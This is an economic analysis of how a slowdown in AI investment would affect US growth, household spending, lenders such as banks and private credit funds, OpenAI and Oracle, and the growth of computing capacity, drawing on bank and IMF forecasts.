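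Goldman's figures also allow a rough estimate of how a cut in AI spending would affect growth. Goldman expects this spending to rise from just over $900 billion a year at the end of 2026 to $1.4 trillion a year by the end of 2027. That increase is worth about 1.4% of GDP but adds 0.6 points to growth, so less than half of the extra money turns into extra US output. If spending instead fell by 30%, or $270 billion, output would drop by about 0.3%. Growth in 2027 would then be about 0.9 points lower than Goldman expects, because the expected 0.6-point boost would also be lost.

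Countries that make chips and other AI equipment, such as Taiwan and South Korea, would bear much of the remaining loss. Kurtenbach (2026) reports in *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* that the US and China account for more than three-quarters of net import demand for these goods.

Other US industries might gain. Baker says investment in buildings other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and businesses in some areas can't find construction workers. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that house building fell at a 3.3% annual rate in the third quarter. Fewer data centres would free up workers and might lower mortgage rates, which are close to 7%. But new houses take time to plan, and developers rarely start many when people are worried about their jobs.

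### Households that own shares

A fall in share prices could do more harm to the economy than the cut in investment. *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Goldman's estimate that gains on AI shares added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year, equal to 0.25% of GDP. Jan Hatzius, Goldman's chief economist, expects this boost to shrink gradually if shares do as well as the bank's strategists predict, and faster if AI shares keep falling.

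Gita Gopinath, a Harvard economist who was the second most senior official at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) until 2025, is more worried. In October 2025 she calculated in *The Economist* that a crash as large as the dot-com crash would cost US households more than $20 trillion. She expected this to reduce growth in consumer spending by 3.5 percentage points and GDP growth by 2 points, before counting any fall in investment. Her estimates imply that households would spend about 3.5 cents less for each dollar they lost, an ordinary assumption among economists.

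The S&P 500 roughly halved after the dot-com peak. A 27% fall would be about half as large, so on Gopinath's figures it would take a little over 1 point off growth. Lower AI investment would take off another 0.9 points, for a total of about 2. The big banks expect the US economy to grow 1.9% to 2.5% in 2027, so growth would more or less stop. Lay-offs and bad loans could turn that into a recession, though rate cuts could prevent one.

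The richest tenth of US households own nearly nine-tenths of the shares held by households. According to 凤凰网, these households have kept spending because shares rose, while poorer ones have struggled with energy costs and benefit cuts. If the rich cut back, no other group has much money to make up for the lost spending.

Most of Goldman's forecasts describe a milder outcome, in which AI spending keeps growing but by less each year, and the economy loses a few tenths of a percentage point of growth. The stock market could be hit harder. Goldman warned in 2025 that the S&P 500's valuation multiple could drop by up to 20%. JPMorgan's economists also expect a "benign" slowdown in AI spending in 2027, but say that investors will magnify any worry about an economy that depends on a single source of growth.

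In its April 2026 *World Economic Outlook*, the IMF warned of a case much closer to an earnings bubble. It said tougher competition could lower the profits investors expect from AI "even if productivity gains are realized". Investment could then fall and share prices could drop abruptly. Peter Berezin makes a similar argument, but he forecasts this outcome, while the IMF treats it as a risk.

### What lenders could lose

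Banks and funds have lent to AI companies whose financial strength varies widely. Goldman Sachs Asset Management estimates that borrowers have issued nearly $600 billion of AI-related debt worldwide so far this year, with only about 40% coming from highly rated hyperscalers. Many of the other borrowers would find it harder than the hyperscalers to repay if demand for AI fell.

Oracle is the financially weakest of the big AI companies. Patterson and Mallaby report that its free cash flow was minus $23.7 billion in its 2026 fiscal year and that in July a rating agency cut its debt to one notch above junk. Many funds can own only investment-grade bonds, so one more cut would force them to sell their Oracle bonds. Oracle is also becoming the largest non-financial borrower in the investment-grade index.

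Patterson and Mallaby cite a *Wall Street Journal* estimate that nine large technology companies had about $3 trillion of AI-related commitments off their balance sheets. Much of this must be future rent and purchases, which are less dangerous than loans of the same size, but the companies would still have to pay for them in a slump.

Private credit funds, which lend to companies directly instead of buying their bonds, also finance many data centres. Slok worries less about these funds than about the bond market, because they borrow far less than the investment banks that failed in 2008. A bank with $30 of assets for each dollar of its own money loses all of that money if the assets fall by just over 3%. US law limits the main type of listed private credit fund to $2 of borrowing for each dollar of its own, so its assets could lose a third of their value before its lenders lost anything.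 Insurers that finance data centres are unlikely to face a sudden run, because they owe their customers money over decades.

Slok's comparison is sound, but his employer, Apollo, is a large private lender and is due to help lead SpaceX's $40.2 billion AI financing. Sebastian Mallaby objected that trouble at the worst 10% of lenders might be enough to frighten everyone. Slok replied that it depends on how carefully each lender checked its borrowers, which is true, but his reply doesn't establish how careful they were.

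Banks are exposed indirectly, because they lend to the funds. Goldman Sachs Asset Management's *Staying Active Amid Complexity in 2026* (2025) put seven large US banks' loans to private equity and private credit at $360 billion, about 11% of their lending. If a tenth of those loans failed and the banks recovered half of that money, they would lose $18 billion, less than JPMorgan alone earns in half a year. A banking crisis like that of 2008 looks unlikely on these numbers. But 金融界's *IMF报告警告全球经济与金融风险* (2026) reports that the IMF was concerned about the financing links between AI companies, which could spread one company's trouble to others whose accounts look healthy.

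### How AI developers depend on other people's money

A shortage of capital would affect OpenAI first. At its third-quarter rate of loss, it needs about $44 billion a year from investors or lenders. Anthropic roughly covers its current costs, but it can meet its spending commitments only if its revenue keeps growing fast. Google and Meta can pay for their own models out of advertising profits, so they would be the last to run short.

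OpenAI and Oracle each depend on the other's ability to raise money. According to Patterson and Mallaby, OpenAI agreed to buy about $300 billion of computing from Oracle over roughly five years from 2027. That is $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue at the end of September, and Oracle might not get its rent if investors stopped funding OpenAI. Oracle, in turn, has to raise the money to build 4.5 gigawatts of data centres, which would use about as much electricity as four or five large nuclear reactors produce. If lenders stopped funding Oracle, OpenAI might not get those data centres even if it could pay for them.

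Mallaby reasonably infers from the size of the contract and the state of Oracle's finances that trouble at OpenAI would probably spread to Oracle. Oracle could rent the data centres to somebody else while computing capacity is scarce, but it would probably no longer be scarce if AI profits fell.

Venture capital is unlikely to fill the gap. Slok says that 87% of it already goes to AI, so little is left to divert from other industries. It can also fall quickly. US venture investment fell by about 80% between 2000 and 2002, even though the internet kept growing. Customers might cut back at the same time. Lichtenberg reports Slok's view that companies outside the technology sector are starting to see spending on AI models as a cost that hurts their margins.

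### What would happen to computing power

Less money for data centres would slow the growth of computing power, but only a very deep cut would make the total shrink. Hyperscalers spent about $1.1 trillion on capex from 2021 to 2025 and another $739 billion in 2026. If they spend $1.1 trillion in 2027, as analysts expect, their cumulative spending since 2021 will grow by about 60%. If they instead spent 30% less than in 2026, it would still grow by 28%. These figures include buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and don't account for old chips going out of use or for improvements in chips, which add computing power for the same money.

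The effect also depends on why profits fall. If chip prices drop by 30% because new factories open, a hyperscaler can cut its chip budget by 30% and still buy as many chips as before. Chipmakers' profits would collapse, but AI developers would have the same computing power. If profits fall because investors and lenders refuse to pay for more data centres, developers get less computing power than they planned for. Berezin's bubble could burst either way, but only a loss of funding would do much to slow AI development.

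A developer that had to cut its computing bill would probably cut training first, because running a model for paying customers brings in money straight away, while training the next one may take months and earns nothing until release. Weaker developers would then fall behind those with profits, and AI development would become more concentrated in a few large companies. This is a guess, because no large AI developer has yet had to make such a cut.

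Existing data centres would mostly stay open. CoreWeave generally signs up a customer before it buys chips, so if it ran short of new contracts, it would stop expanding before its existing buildings emptied. Even if an owner went bankrupt, its creditors would want to keep renting out the chips for anything above the cost of power and staff. Developers with cash could then rent them cheaply, as internet companies did with the fibre-optic cable that telecoms companies had laid in the 1990s. They would have less time to benefit than the internet companies did, since Mallaby says AI chips lose about half their resale value in three years.
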